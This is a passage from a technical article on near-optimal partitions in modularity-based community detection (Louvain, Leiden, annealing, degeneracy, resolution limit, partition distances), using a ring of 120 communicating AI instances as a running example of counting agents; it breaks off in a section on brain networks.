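# Near-optimal partitions in community detection and the problem of counting agents

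## From an interaction log to a partition and its modularity score

Community detection divides a network into groups whose members have many links to one another and few to the rest of the network. Researchers have used it on friendships, phone calls, web pages and the chemical reactions inside cells. The most common approach gives each possible division a score, called its modularity, and searches for the division that scores highest. Nobody has to specify the number of groups beforehand, which makes the approach tempting for counting the separate things in a system.

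Suppose 120 instances of an AI model, each a running copy with its own context, work in 24 teams of five. Within a team, every pair of instances exchanges messages. Each team also has one link to the next, and the last team links to the first, so the teams form a ring. Someone with only the message log wants to know how many agents there are. The answer could be 120 if each instance counts as an agent, 24 if each team does, or one if the whole ring does. One could also defend a number in between.

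### Turning the log into a graph

A log is a list of events, each with a sender, a receiver, a time and some content. To turn it into a network (or graph), an analyst has to choose what the nodes are, which events link two nodes, and whether the links carry weights. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, made these choices for the records of a Belgian mobile phone company. Each of 2.6 million customers became a node, and the weight of the link between two customers was the total number of calls between them over six months. The graph leaves out who placed each call, what they talked about and whether the calls all fell in one week.

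For the 120 instances the simplest choice will do. Each instance is a node, and two instances have a link if they exchanged any messages at all, with no direction and no weight. (What should count as a node or a link in a real log of AI systems is much less obvious.)

A partition divides all the nodes into groups, with each node in exactly one group. Pozo Montaño and Taboh (2026), in *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective*, call this a disjoint assignment, whereas an overlapping assignment allows a node to belong to several groups. An instance that served two teams equally would therefore still have to go to one of them. A community is a group of nodes with more links among themselves than expected under a stated null model, which is a recipe for random networks that serves as the baseline.

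### The modularity formula

Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, write the modularity of a partition as

Q = sum over groups of [ e/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network and e is the number of links inside the group. The degree of a node is the number of links it has, and d is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. A link inside the group adds two to d, because both its ends are in the group, and a link that leaves the group adds one.

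The first term, e/m, is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected by chance if every link were cut in the middle and the 2m loose ends were rejoined at random, which would leave each node with the same number of links. A randomly chosen end belongs to the group with probability d/2m, so both ends of a new link belong to it with probability of about (d/2m)².

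In the running example, each team of five has 10 pairs and so 10 internal links. Each team also adds one link to the next team, so the network has m = 24 × 11 = 264 links. A team's total degree is 22, with twenty ends from its internal links and two from the links to its neighbours on the ring. Each team contributes 10/264 − (22/528)², or 0.03788 − 0.00174, and the 24 contributions add up to Q = 0.8674. Good and colleagues, who use this network as an illustration, give the same figure. The score is high because each team has ten internal links, while random rewiring would leave it with less than half a link on average.

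The other two obvious answers score poorly. With all 120 instances in one group, every link is internal, but the expected fraction of internal links under the null model is also 1, so Q = 1 − 1 = 0. With each instance in its own group, no link is internal and Q is about −0.008. Brandes, Delling and colleagues describe the trade-off in *Maximizing Modularity is hard*. Q rises when the first term is large, which tends to happen with a few large groups that contain most of the links, and when the subtracted second term is small, which happens with many groups of small total degree. The 24 teams lie between these extremes, although other partitions of the ring score at least as well.

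The score also depends on the earlier choices about the graph. In a weighted network, e, m and d become sums of weights. If every pair of teammates exchanged 50 messages and each link between teams carried only one, the same 24 teams would score 0.956.

### Why one has to search for the best partition

Although the formula is simple, there are far too many partitions to score them all and keep the best. The number of ways to partition n things is the nth Bell number. NIST's *Set Partitions* gives 52 for five nodes and 115,975 for ten. OEIS's *Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives 51,724,158,235,372 for 20 nodes, which is only four of the 24 teams. A computer that scored a billion partitions a second would need more than 14 hours for those four teams. Even if we kept every team whole and chose only which teams to join, 24 teams would allow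 about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ partitions, which would take the same computer about 14 years.

A problem with a long list of possible answers can still be easy, since a clever algorithm can often avoid going through the list. For modularity, however, Brandes and colleagues proved that no fast and always correct algorithm is likely to exist. They started from a puzzle already known to be hard, which is to sort 3k whole numbers into k sets with equal sums, and showed how to turn any case of it into a network. The network has k cliques, which are sets of nodes in which every pair is linked, and one extra node for each number. The extra node for the number 3, for example, has three links into every clique. The best partition of this network puts each clique in its own group and spreads the extra nodes so that the groups' total degrees are as equal as possible. It reaches a certain score only if the numbers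 can be sorted into sets with equal sums. An algorithm that always found the maximum modularity quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and with it every problem in the large class known as NP, which is what it means for modularity maximization to be NP-hard.

Finding a partition that is provably close to the best is also hard in general. According to *Network Clustering via Maximizing Modularity* (2016), it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has any partition with a score above zero, so no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

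These results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. Pozo Montaño and Taboh describe an exact method that solved benchmark networks of more than 100 nodes to proven optimality in around four minutes, though it optimized a variant of the score called modularity density. Such methods may well be able to solve a network of 120 instances. For networks with many thousands or millions of nodes, analysts rely on heuristics, which usually find a high score but don't guarantee how close it is to the best one.

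### Louvain, Leiden and simulated annealing

The most popular heuristic is the Louvain method, which Blondel and colleagues introduced in 2008. It starts with each node in its own group and then alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, the algorithm takes the nodes one at a time. For each node, it computes how much Q would change if the node moved to each of its neighbours' groups. It makes the move that raises Q the most, or leaves the node where it is if no move raises Q. It repeats this for all the nodes until no single move raises Q.

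The computation takes little time because it needs only local numbers. When a lone node with k links joins a group of total degree d, to which it has l links, Q changes by l/m − kd/(2m²). Assume that each team's two outside links belong to two different members, so that three members have four links and two have five. At the start, an instance with four links gains 0.00367 by joining a teammate that also has four, and 0.00364 by joining one that has five. Two of its teammates have four links, so two moves tie for the largest gain, and the program needs a rule for choosing between them.

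The second phase shrinks the network by turning each group into a single node. The links between two groups become one link with their combined weight. Links inside a group become a loop from the new node to itself, which keeps Q unchanged. The first phase then runs again on the smaller network, and the method stops when another round brings no improvement. On a ring of 30 five-node cliques, the first round found the 30 cliques and the second merged them in pairs, which gave a higher score.

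The randomness in Louvain comes from the order in which it visits the nodes. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023), a retrospective that shares its main title with the original 2008 paper, describes a version that numbers the nodes at random and visits them in that order. The 2008 paper had already noted that the output depends on the order. Its preliminary tests suggested that the order has little effect on modularity, but partitions with similar scores can still differ.

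Louvain also has a defect that went largely unnoticed for ten years. A single node may be the only link between two halves of a community. If the algorithm moves that node elsewhere, the halves become disconnected, yet moving any one of the remaining nodes may still lower modularity, so they all stay. The second phase then merges the whole community into one node, and the algorithm can no longer split it. In *From Louvain to Leiden*, Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) found that up to 25% of the communities in their experiments were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

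Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a refinement phase between the two phases of Louvain. This phase splits each group from the first phase into single nodes and merges them again within the group, which may produce several subgroups. The subgroups become the nodes of the smaller network, where those from the same group start together but the algorithm can separate them. Traag and colleagues proved that every community Leiden returns is connected. Leiden also found partitions with higher modularity. On a network of 317,080 nodes from the computer science bibliography DBLP, its highest modularity in ten runs was 0.8387, compared with 0.8262 for Louvain.

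Leiden uses randomness in two places. It queues all nodes in random order, visits each once, and then revisits only those whose neighborhoods have changed. During refinement, it draws at random from the mergers that raise Q, with larger increases more likely to be chosen.

Louvain and Leiden never make a move that lowers Q, so they can stop at a partition that no permitted move improves even though a better one exists. Simulated annealing, an older and slower technique, sometimes accepts moves that lower Q. Guimerà and Amaral applied it to the metabolism of twelve organisms in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*. Their program proposes a random change, which may be moving one node, merging two groups or splitting one. It accepts every change that does not lower Q. It accepts a change that would lower Q by x with probability exp(−x/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts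 high and falls by half a percent after each round.

For the 120 instances, one round at the usual setting would consist of 14,400 proposals to move a single node and 120 to merge or split groups. Moving an instance with no outside links from its own team into another lowers Q by 0.0153. The program would accept that move about 22% of the time at T = 0.01, and about once in four million attempts at T = 0.001. Early rounds therefore often accept moves that lower Q, while late rounds accept almost none. Because both the proposals and the decisions to accept them depend on chance, two runs can end with different partitions. *Modular co-evolution of metabolic networks* (2007) therefore ran the procedure 30 times on the human metabolic network, each time with a different random seed.

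### The number of groups as a result

None of the three procedures needs the number of groups in advance. This is due to the score as much as to the algorithms. If an analyst looked for the partition with the fewest links between groups, the best result would always be a single group unless the analyst fixed the number of groups first. Blondel and colleagues note in their retrospective that modularity allows comparisons between partitions with different numbers of groups. Guimerà and Amaral stress the same point about their own method, which found between 11 and 19 modules depending on the organism. An analyst who doesn't know how many agents to expect could likewise run one of these procedures on the log of the 120 instances and get a number.

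There is also some evidence that the groups can correspond to something outside the graph. In 35 of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 customers in the Belgian phone network, more than 85% of the customers spoke the same language, although the algorithm used only call counts. The number of communities is harder to state because Louvain produced a hierarchy of six levels for that network, with a different number of groups at each. Blondel and colleagues analysed the 261 communities at the top level that had more than 100 customers.

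## Why so many partitions score almost the same

A perfect optimizer run on the log of the 120 instances would join the 24 teams into twelve neighbouring pairs, because that raises the modularity from 0.8674 to 0.8712. More than 100,000 other partitions score between those two values, and they contain from 12 to 24 groups.

*Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy* (Grassetti and Mastrandrea, 2026) defines near-optimal partitions using a tolerance, ε. A partition is near-optimal if its score is at most ε below the maximum, and degeneracy means that many different partitions meet this condition. The definition leaves the choice of ε open. For scale, Leiden's best score on the DBLP network was 0.0125 higher than Louvain's, so two analysts' scores can differ by that much just because they used different software.

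### What a merger costs

The basic reason for degeneracy is a short calculation by Good and colleagues. Take a partition into clearly separate groups and merge two of them, i and j. If the groups have total degrees dᵢ and dⱼ, and eᵢⱼ links run between them, the score changes by

ΔQ = eᵢⱼ/m − 2 (dᵢ/2m)(dⱼ/2m)

The first term is a gain because the links between the two groups become internal. The second is a loss because modularity subtracts the square of each group's share of the link ends, and the square of the merged group's share is larger than the sum of the two original squares by twice the product of the two shares.

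If the network consists of k groups of similar total degree, each has about 1/k of all the link ends, so the loss from merging two of them is about 2/k². The gain cannot be negative, so a merger lowers Q by at most about 2/k². This limit shrinks as the number of groups grows, from 0.005 with 20 groups to 0.0002 with 100.

The number of possible mergers also grows quickly with k. If the groups form a chain, with one link between each group and the next, each link can be cut or kept. That gives 2^(k−1) partitions, or 524,288 for 20 groups. This is the minimum for k connected groups, because a chain uses the fewest links that can connect them. If every group is linked to every other, any combination of groups is possible, and the number of partitions is the kth Bell number, which is about 52 trillion for 20 groups.

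These totals include some very bad partitions, such as the one that puts everything in a single group and scores zero. One merger has a penalty of 2/k², and the penalties of several mergers add up. If no group takes part in more than one merger, there are at most k/2 mergers, and together they lower the score by at most 1/k. On a chain of 20 groups, 10,946 partitions meet this condition, and each further group multiplies the number by about 1.6. The number of partitions within 1/k of the maximum therefore grows exponentially with k, even though 1/k shrinks. Grassetti and Mastrandrea write that at least 2^(k−1) partitions have scores "arbitrarily close" to the maximum. That is too strong, because any one network has a finite number of scores, so a small enough tolerance leaves only partitions that tie for the maximum.

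Good and colleagues had to reconcile their result with earlier work by Massen and Doye, who argued that modular networks have a strong peak around the best partition. Both claims can be true. A network of 120 nodes has more than 10¹¹⁵ partitions, and although nearly all of them score badly, there are still far too many good ones to treat as one answer.

Networks with groups inside groups have a further kind of near-tie. Suppose the best partition contains one group made of subgroups a and b, and another made of c and d. Someone could instead put a with c and b with d. If the four subgroups have equal total degrees, the expected terms cancel and the change in score is just

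ΔQ = [(e_ac + e_bd) − (e_ab + e_cd)]/m

Only the difference in the numbers of links matters. If a department has four teams with two links between every pair, the three ways to arrange them as two groups of two all score exactly the same.

Good and colleagues expect such swaps to lower the score much less than mergers do, which is true when the subgroups have nearly the same number of links to one another. In a sparse network, a difference of one link can make this expectation fail. On the ring, when four consecutive teams form two neighbouring pairs, regrouping them into the middle two and the outer two leaves one fewer link inside the groups. This lowers the score by 0.0038, slightly more than the largest possible penalty for merging two teams, 0.0035. For a more typical hierarchy, Good and colleagues drew 100 networks from a model with 256 nodes in nested groups and sampled 1,199 partitions.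 Nearly all the high-scoring ones mixed subgroups from different levels of the hierarchy.

### Counting the partitions of the ring

The ring is regular enough to count the near-optimal set exactly. Suppose neighbouring teams merge into j groups (at least two), where a group contains l teams and l may differ from group to group. Then j of the 264 links run between groups. A group of l teams has l/24 of all the link ends. The score is therefore

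Q = 1 − j/264 − (sum of l²)/576

By this formula, twelve pairs beat the 24 single teams by exactly 1/264, which is what one link contributes to the score.

Merging two neighbouring single teams adds 1/264 to Q for the link between them and subtracts 2/576 for the expected term, a net gain of 1/3168, or about 0.0003. A partition with p neighbouring pairs and all other teams on their own has 24 − p groups and scores p/3168 more than the partition that keeps all 24 teams separate. The number of ways to choose p such pairs, with no team in two of them, is 24/(24 − p) times the number of ways to choose p things from 24 − p. For seven pairs, this gives 24/17 × 19,448, or 27,456 partitions.

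| Groups | Neighbouring pairs | Q | Number of partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.8674 | 1 |
| 23 | 1 | 0.8677 | 24 |
| 22 | 2 | 0.8681 | 252 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.8684 | 1,520 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.8687 | 5,814 |
| 19 | 5 | 0.8690 | 14,688 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.8693 | 24,752 |
| 17 | 7 | 0.8696 | 27,456 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.8699 | 19,305 |
| 15 | 9 | 0.8703 | 8,008 |
| 14 | 10 | 0.8706 | 1,716 |
| 13 | 11 | 0.8709 | 144 |
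| 12 | 12 | 0.8712 | 2 |

The total is 103,682 partitions. The most common number of groups is 17, which is neither the number of teams nor the number of groups in the best partition. Only one partition has 24 groups, and only two have 12.

With a tolerance below 0.0003, the near-optimal set contains only the two partitions into twelve pairs. With a tolerance of 0.001 it contains 9,870 partitions with 12 to 15 groups, and with 0.002 it contains 81,383 with 12 to 18 groups. All of these are in the table, because any partition that splits a team scores more than 0.005 below the best, and any that puts three teams together scores at least 0.0034 below it. With a tolerance of 0.0038, just large enough to include the partition into 24 separate teams, the set also contains 5,664 partitions that are not in the table. Most of these have one group of three teams.

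Wider tolerances include many more partitions. There are 2²⁴ − 24, or 16,777,192, ways to divide the ring into runs of whole teams. (Good and colleagues give 2ᵏ for a ring of k groups, which is a slight overcount because keeping every link and cutting only one both leave a single group.) These partitions score 0.83 on average, and more than half are within 10% of the best score, the margin that Good and colleagues use for the high "plateau" of the modularity function. If teams can also pair up with teams elsewhere on the ring, about 17.5 trillion partitions into single teams and pairs score at least 0.8258. Leiden would never return most of those, because it guarantees connected communities, but they are still near-optimal at that tolerance.

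Good and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled 997 partitions of this ring with simulated annealing. The low-scoring partitions all split many teams between groups. The high-scoring ones kept teams whole but grouped them in various ways, and none scored clearly highest.

The ring has many near-ties because it has so many clear building blocks, which can be combined with almost no loss in score. With its fully linked teams and single links between them, it seems about as modular as a network can be. This goes against Reichardt and Bornholdt's suggestion in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* that a network with many competing solutions that overlap little is less truly modular. An analyst who finds many near-optimal partitions therefore can't conclude that the network has no real groups.

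### How degeneracy differs from the resolution limit

The preference for pairs over teams is an instance of the resolution limit, a better-known problem with modularity. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that the best-scoring partition can merge small groups even when they are as distinct as groups can be. By the merger formula, merging two groups raises Q whenever they have more links between them than the average under random rewiring, dᵢdⱼ/2m. For two neighbouring teams that average is 22 × 22/528, or 0.92, and they have one link, so merging them raises Q.

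The expected number depends on the size of the whole network, and on a ring of k teams it is 22/k. Single teams therefore score higher than pairs on rings of up to 21 teams, the same at 22, and lower on larger rings. Above 66 teams, groups of three score higher than pairs, and above 132, groups of four score higher than groups of three. If an operator inserted 50 teams on the far side of the ring, the best partition would put the original teams mostly in threes, although the links among nearly all of them would not have changed.

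Fortunato and Barthélemy also give a rule of thumb. If two equal groups share one link and each has one link to the rest of the network, the best partition merges them when each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links. On the ring, this threshold is 11.5 and each team has ten internal links, so the rule predicts that neighbouring teams will be merged.

Many partitions can score close to the best one, a problem called degeneracy, even when the resolution limit doesn't affect which partition scores best. In a ring of 20 teams, the best partition keeps all 20 teams separate and scores 0.8591. But the ring has 15,127 partitions into single teams and neighbouring pairs, with 10 to 20 groups, and all of them score within 0.0046 of the best. Scores varied about as little in the ring with four more teams, although its best partition grouped the teams in pairs.

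Good and colleagues construct a weighted network that separates the two problems even more clearly. They remove the links between neighbouring teams and spread the same total weight evenly over links between all pairs of teams. Merging two teams then always lowers the score, so the best partition keeps all 24 teams separate, and this remains true however many teams the analyst adds. But merging any two teams lowers the score by only about 0.0031, and every team can now merge with every other. This network is free of the resolution limit and has more near-optimal partitions that keep each team intact than a sparse network would. Pozo Montaño and Taboh describe the two problems as complementary properties of modularity that call for caution in interpreting its results but do not make it useless.

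### The resolution parameter

An obvious response to the resolution limit is to change how much the expected term counts. Reichardt and Bornholdt's version of modularity multiplies it by a number γ, called the resolution parameter:

Q_γ = sum over groups of [ e/m − γ(d/2m)² ]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary modularity. A larger γ makes large groups more costly and so leads to smaller ones.

Merging two neighbouring teams now changes the score by 1/264 − γ/288, which is zero when γ is 288/264, or about 1.09. The best partition has 12 groups when γ is below that value and 24 when it is above. At that value, all 103,682 partitions in the table have the same score. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) derives the threshold for any two equal groups joined by a single link, and its formula also gives 1.09 for the ring.

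Raising γ also reduces degeneracy. With γ = 2, merging two neighbouring teams lowers the score by 0.0032, so a tolerance of 0.0038 admits only the partition into 24 teams and the 24 partitions that merge a single neighbouring pair. With γ = 1, the same tolerance admitted 109,346 partitions. Good and colleagues accept that a γ above 1 helps somewhat, while a γ below 1 makes degeneracy worse.

*Community detection in networks* (2016), a user guide to the field, describes a sensible way to choose γ, which is to repeat the search at each value and look for values where the results agree. On the ring, the partition into twelve pairs is best for γ between about 0.36 and 1.09. The 24 teams are best from 1.09 to roughly 25, where single instances begin to break away. Someone who scanned a wide range of γ would have good reason to prefer the teams.

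However, it helps that the ring's groups are all the same size. Lancichinetti and Fortunato show that when sizes differ, a low γ merges small groups, while a high γ splits large ones. Large groups split because even a group whose members are linked at random can be cut into two halves with fewer links between them than expected, and a high γ makes such a cut raise the score. Their example network has two cliques of 13 nodes each and one large random group whose nodes have 100 links on average. Once the random group has more than about 230 nodes, no γ both keeps it whole and keeps the cliques apart.

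The same can happen with agents. Suppose the ring also had a larger group of 60 instances, each of which exchanged messages with about ten others in the group, chosen at random, and that only two links connected this group to the rest of the network. By Lancichinetti and Fortunato's formulas, the γ needed to keep neighbouring teams apart is about 2.4 times the γ at which the group of 60 starts to split. Any choice of γ would therefore merge neighbouring teams or split the large group, and the number of groups would depend on which error the analyst accepted.

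The formula also doesn't determine which γ to use. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, note that no principle selects the value in advance. According to the user guide, this is because analysts usually don't know the sizes of the communities. Choosing γ = 2 for the ring because it returns the teams assumes that the teams are the right answer. Whatever the value of γ, degeneracy returns in larger networks, because a merger can now lower the score by at most 2γ/k², which still shrinks towards zero as the number of groups grows.

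### Nodes with few links

Near-optimal partitions can also arise without any mergers. A node with only one or two links contributes very little to the score, so moving it to another group barely changes the score. If a network has thousands of such nodes, different combinations of these moves produce many partitions with nearly the same score.

Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026), in *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, use this idea to criticize the use of Leiden in GraphRAG, where a language model turns a collection of documents into a network of entities and their relationships. Leiden divides this network into communities, and the language model summarizes each one to help answer questions about the whole collection. These networks are very sparse. In Hossain and Sarıyüce's data, the average node had 2.9 to 4.4 links, and 55–60% of nodes had only one.

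Their theorem covers networks in which the average degree, a, stays bounded as the network grows and a fixed share of the nodes have at most d links. If N nodes have that few links and the network has m links in total, they claim that at least 2^(N/(d+1)) partitions are near-optimal for any tolerance above d(2 + a)/(2m). This is a very strong claim because that threshold shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the network.

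Moving a node with d links changes the number of internal links by at most d, so the first term of Q changes by at most d/m. The expected term changes by at most about the same amount, so one move lowers Q by at most about 2d/m. The proof then selects at least N/(d+1) of these nodes, no two of which are linked. Each can stay in its group in the best partition or move to another, and these two options per node give the exponential number of partitions.

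Moving one node lowers modularity by something like 1/n in a network of n nodes, but the proof allows a fixed fraction of the nodes to move at once, so the total loss stays constant as the network grows. For d = 2 and an average degree of 2, the proof bounds this loss at 4/3 + 1/9, or about 1.44. Modularity can only lie between −0.5 and 1, so a tolerance of 1.44 includes almost any partition. The proof therefore establishes the exponential number of partitions only at a tolerance where it means very little.

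The theorem as stated is also false. A counterexample is a cycle of 10,000 nodes, each with two links. The best partition cuts the cycle into 100 stretches of 100 nodes and scores 0.98. If the theorem were true, at least 2³³³³ partitions, or about 10¹⁰⁰³, would score within just over 0.0004 of this. But a partition that good can cut at most 122 of the 10,000 links, and fewer than 10⁵⁵⁰ partitions cut that few.

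A weaker version of the theorem still holds. The bound on a single move applies to any starting partition, so the bounds for successive moves add up. For a fixed tolerance ε, one can therefore move about εm/(2d) low-degree nodes and stay within the tolerance. This number is a fixed fraction of the network, so the number of ways to choose which nodes to move grows exponentially with the network's size. On the cycle of 10,000 nodes, a tolerance of 0.01 allows 24 moves, and there are more than 10⁷² ways to choose the 24 nodes. Doubling the length of the cycle roughly squares that number. If the tolerance shrinks as the network grows, as in the original statement, this argument allows only a fixed number of moves, and the number of choices no longer grows exponentially.

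Hossain and Sarıyüce's main idea holds up, though it applies less to Leiden than they suggest. Many of the partitions that the theorem counts put a node in a group where it has no links. Any move that takes a single-link node out of its neighbour's group does this. Leiden guarantees connected communities, which rules out these partitions. Nodes with one link in each of two groups are a more serious source of ambiguity, since they can be placed in either group.

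### Disagreement about membership and about the count

The original ring has no such nodes. Every instance has at least four links, and moving an instance to another team lowers the score by more than 0.01. But if 24 couriers join the system, one between each pair of neighbouring teams, and each exchanges messages with one member of each team, there are many near-ties. As long as the teams stay separate, each courier can be grouped with the team on its left or right. That gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, partitions, all with 24 groups and with scores that differ by at most 0.00025.

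The couriers create membership ambiguity, where near-optimal partitions disagree on which nodes belong together. This would not matter to an analyst who only wanted the number of groups, at least as long as the teams stayed separate. Merging whole teams also creates count ambiguity, where near-optimal partitions disagree on how many groups there are. In general, moving a few low-degree nodes between existing groups changes the membership but not the number of groups, while each merger lowers that number by one.

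Partitions with the same number of groups can still differ in membership. The two best partitions of the ring both have twelve groups but share none of them, because every team paired with its left neighbour in one partition is paired with its right neighbour in the other. Swaps between subgroups in a hierarchical network also change the membership of groups without changing their number.

*Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection* (Morea, 2026) similarly distinguishes uncertainty about where the boundaries lie, for a fixed number of groups, from uncertainty about the number of groups. Morea runs Louvain with random node orders until new partitions become rare, and identifies the nodes that are grouped with different nodes in different runs. He holds the other nodes fixed and tries the possible assignments of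 the uncertain ones. On a ring of five six-node cliques with a few loosely attached nodes, Louvain usually reached the top score, but the search found other partitions with essentially the same score. A noisy ring of 50 cliques had many high-scoring partitions that Louvain rarely returned. Even a long series of runs may therefore underestimate the number of near-optimal partitions.

Morea also found that the number of exact ties depends on how an analyst rounds the link weights. In a network of European research collaborations, rounding to two decimals gave many partitions the same top score, while rounding to three separated some of them. A small difference in weight would also break the tie in the ring. If one link between two neighbouring teams had a weight of 1.01 and all the others a weight of 1, the partition that pairs those two teams would score about 0.00004 higher than the other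 best partition. That 1% difference in a single link would give the analyst a unique optimum and determine which of its two neighbours each team is paired with.

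## How far near-optimal partitions differ in membership and in number of groups

Near-ties in modularity would do little harm if the tied partitions were almost identical. An analyst with two equally good partitions of the 120 instances therefore needs to know how much they differ, and whether the difference is in which instances are grouped together, in the number of groups, or in both. Researchers compare partitions using measures that ignore group labels, since group 3 in one run may be group 7 in the next.

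### Variation of information and the adjusted Rand index

The variation of information (VI) measures the difference between two partitions, A and B, as the sum of two terms. The first is the information we still need, averaged over all nodes, to identify a node's group in B once we know its group in A. The second is the same quantity with A and B swapped. The unit is the bit, which is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The VI is zero only when the partitions are identical.

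Good and colleagues give a version of the formula that needs only counts of nodes:

VI = −(1/n) × sum over i and j of [ nᵢⱼ log₂( nᵢⱼ² / (nᵢnⱼ) ) ]

Here n is the number of nodes in the network, nᵢ is the size of group i in the first partition, nⱼ is the size of group j in the second, and nᵢⱼ is the number of nodes in both groups.

The two best partitions of the ring tie exactly, and each consists of twelve pairs of neighbouring teams. Each group of ten instances in one partition shares five instances with each of two groups in the other. Knowing an instance's group in the first partition leaves two equally likely groups in the second, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same is true in reverse, so the VI is 2 bits. In the formula, every overlap has nᵢⱼ = 5 and nᵢ = nⱼ = 10, so each logarithm is log₂(25/100) = −2.

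The partition into 24 single teams is only 1 bit from either of these, because an instance's team determines its pair, while its pair leaves one bit of uncertainty about its team. The two partitions with twelve groups are thus twice as far from each other as either is from the one with 24. Two analysts who both report twelve agents may still disagree about every boundary between neighbouring teams.

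The same holds across the 103,682 partitions of the ring into single teams and neighbouring pairs. The VI between any two of these partitions is the number of mergers found in only one of them, divided by 12. Two partitions drawn at random from this set differ on average in about ten of the 24 possible mergers, or 0.80 bits, but their numbers of groups differ by only 1.6. The two best partitions differ in all 24 mergers, so they are further apart than any other two in the set.

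The adjusted Rand index compares partitions by pairs of nodes. The 120 instances form 7,140 pairs. Each of the two best partitions puts 540 of these pairs in the same group, and 240 pairs are together in both. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs that are either together in both partitions or apart in both. It is 0.92 here, but a high value is almost guaranteed because most pairs are apart in any partition into small groups.

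The adjusted index corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (a − E) / (M − E)

In this formula, a is the number of pairs of nodes that are together in both partitions, and M is the average of the number together in each. E is the value of a expected when the nodes are shuffled at random and the group sizes are kept. Identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. For the two best partitions of the ring, E is 540 × 540/7,140, or 40.8, so the index is (240 − 40.8)/(540 − 40.8), or about 0.40. Each of them scores about 0.60 against the 24 teams, so by this measure too, each is closer to a partition with a different number of groups than to the other best partition.

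Values of VI and the adjusted Rand index are hard to compare across networks. The largest possible VI is log₂ n, which is 6.9 bits for 120 nodes, and Good and colleagues warn against comparing VI between networks of different sizes. *Partition Space Maps for Community Detection* (Morea, 2026) lists all 877 partitions of a seven-node network made of two triangles and a node that links them. Two partitions tie for the highest modularity, 0.3672, and differ only in whether the linking node belongs to the left or the right triangle. Moving that node gives a VI of 0.93 bits and an adjusted Rand index of 0.42. On the ring, moving one instance to another team gives a VI of only 0.06 bits, and an adjusted Rand index near 0.4 means that every team has changed partners.

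### The metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*

The most detailed study of near-optimal partitions in a real network is still the one by Good and colleagues. It uses the metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The network's largest connected part has 482 nodes and 1,223 links.

Good and colleagues collected 1,199 partitions with simulated annealing, one from each run. Each run started from a random partition. A quarter of the runs continued until they reached a local optimum, where no permitted change was likely to raise the score. The others stopped at a random step, so that the sample also covered lower scores. Good and colleagues then placed the partitions on a plane so that the distances between them roughly matched the VI, and used modularity as the height. The result was a broad, rugged high region with no clear peak. Their mapping method can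 smooth out bumps, but they argue that it cannot create them.

Having many near-optimal partitions might still be harmless if they disagreed only about a few small groups. To test this, Good and colleagues took each locally optimal partition, kept its largest groups and merged all the others into one. If the partitions differed mainly in their small groups, merging those groups should remove most of the distance between partitions. Keeping only the nine largest groups reduced the mean distance by just 0.05%. In a random graph where every node had the same number of links as before, the same step reduced it by 13%.

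The figure of 0.05% is less striking than it looks. The test doesn't change partitions with nine or fewer groups. Good and colleagues say that there were too few of these to explain the result, but partitions with ten groups don't change either, because only one group is left to merge. The results from keeping fewer groups are more informative. The mean distance fell below half its original value only when they kept no more than the two largest groups. The VI gives every node equal weight, so large groups were always likely to account for much of the distance, but the partitions clearly don't share a stable set of large groups. The networks of two other bacteria, with 354 and 300 nodes, gave similar results.

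Good and colleagues also conclude that the near-optimal partitions of the random graph agree more about the largest groups than those of the real network do. The percentages don't establish this, because each is a fraction of the mean distance for that network. A larger drop shows only that small groups account for a larger share of the disagreement. The partitions of the random graph could still be further apart overall.

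Some research questions need only a summary of the partition, so Good and colleagues also checked whether the distribution of group sizes and the mean module density were stable. They define mean module density as the number of links inside a group divided by its number of nodes, averaged over the groups. For this comparison they added a second set of partitions from the Louvain method.

Mean density was more stable than the distribution of group sizes. It averaged 1.421 in the annealing sample, with a standard deviation of 0.223, about 16% of the mean. The distribution of group sizes varied a great deal between partitions, so any estimate of how large this organism's modules are would depend heavily on which good partition the program happened to return.

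Louvain made both summaries look more certain than they were. The standard deviation of its mean density was 0.095, less than half the value from annealing. Its average mean density was also higher than annealing's, at 1.520. The gap between the two averages is only 7%, but about seven times its standard error, so more runs of Louvain would be unlikely to close it. An analyst who repeated Louvain several hundred times would see consistent results and could easily mistake them for a property of the network.

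Different search methods found largely different partitions, even when both were forms of simulated annealing. Good and colleagues compared 301 distinct partitions from Louvain with 292 from annealing that moved single nodes and 200 from annealing that could also merge and split groups. The partitions in all three sets had high modularity, but the sets hardly overlapped. Good and colleagues therefore recommend particular caution with deterministic algorithms, which return the same partition every time and so reveal none of the alternatives.

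The peak that Massen and Doye described stands out only in comparison with the many bad partitions. Among the good ones, no partition is clearly best in the samples from *T. pallidum*. Good and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling was biased. For an unbiased sample, they point to Massen and Doye's approach, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly through the partitions and visits each with a known probability. Even a biased sample can show that very different good partitions exist, though not how common each kind is.

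### Brain networks

In *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, Rubinov and Sporns (2011) gave what they believed was the first report of degeneracy in networks of brain activity. They used brain scans of people at rest from 18 research sites. Each site had one network, averaged over its participants, with 112 brain regions as nodes. Every pair of regions had a link, whose weight was positive if their activity tended to rise and fall together and negative if it tended to move in opposite directions. Their version of modularity rewards positive weights inside groups and, to a lesser degree, negative weights between groups.

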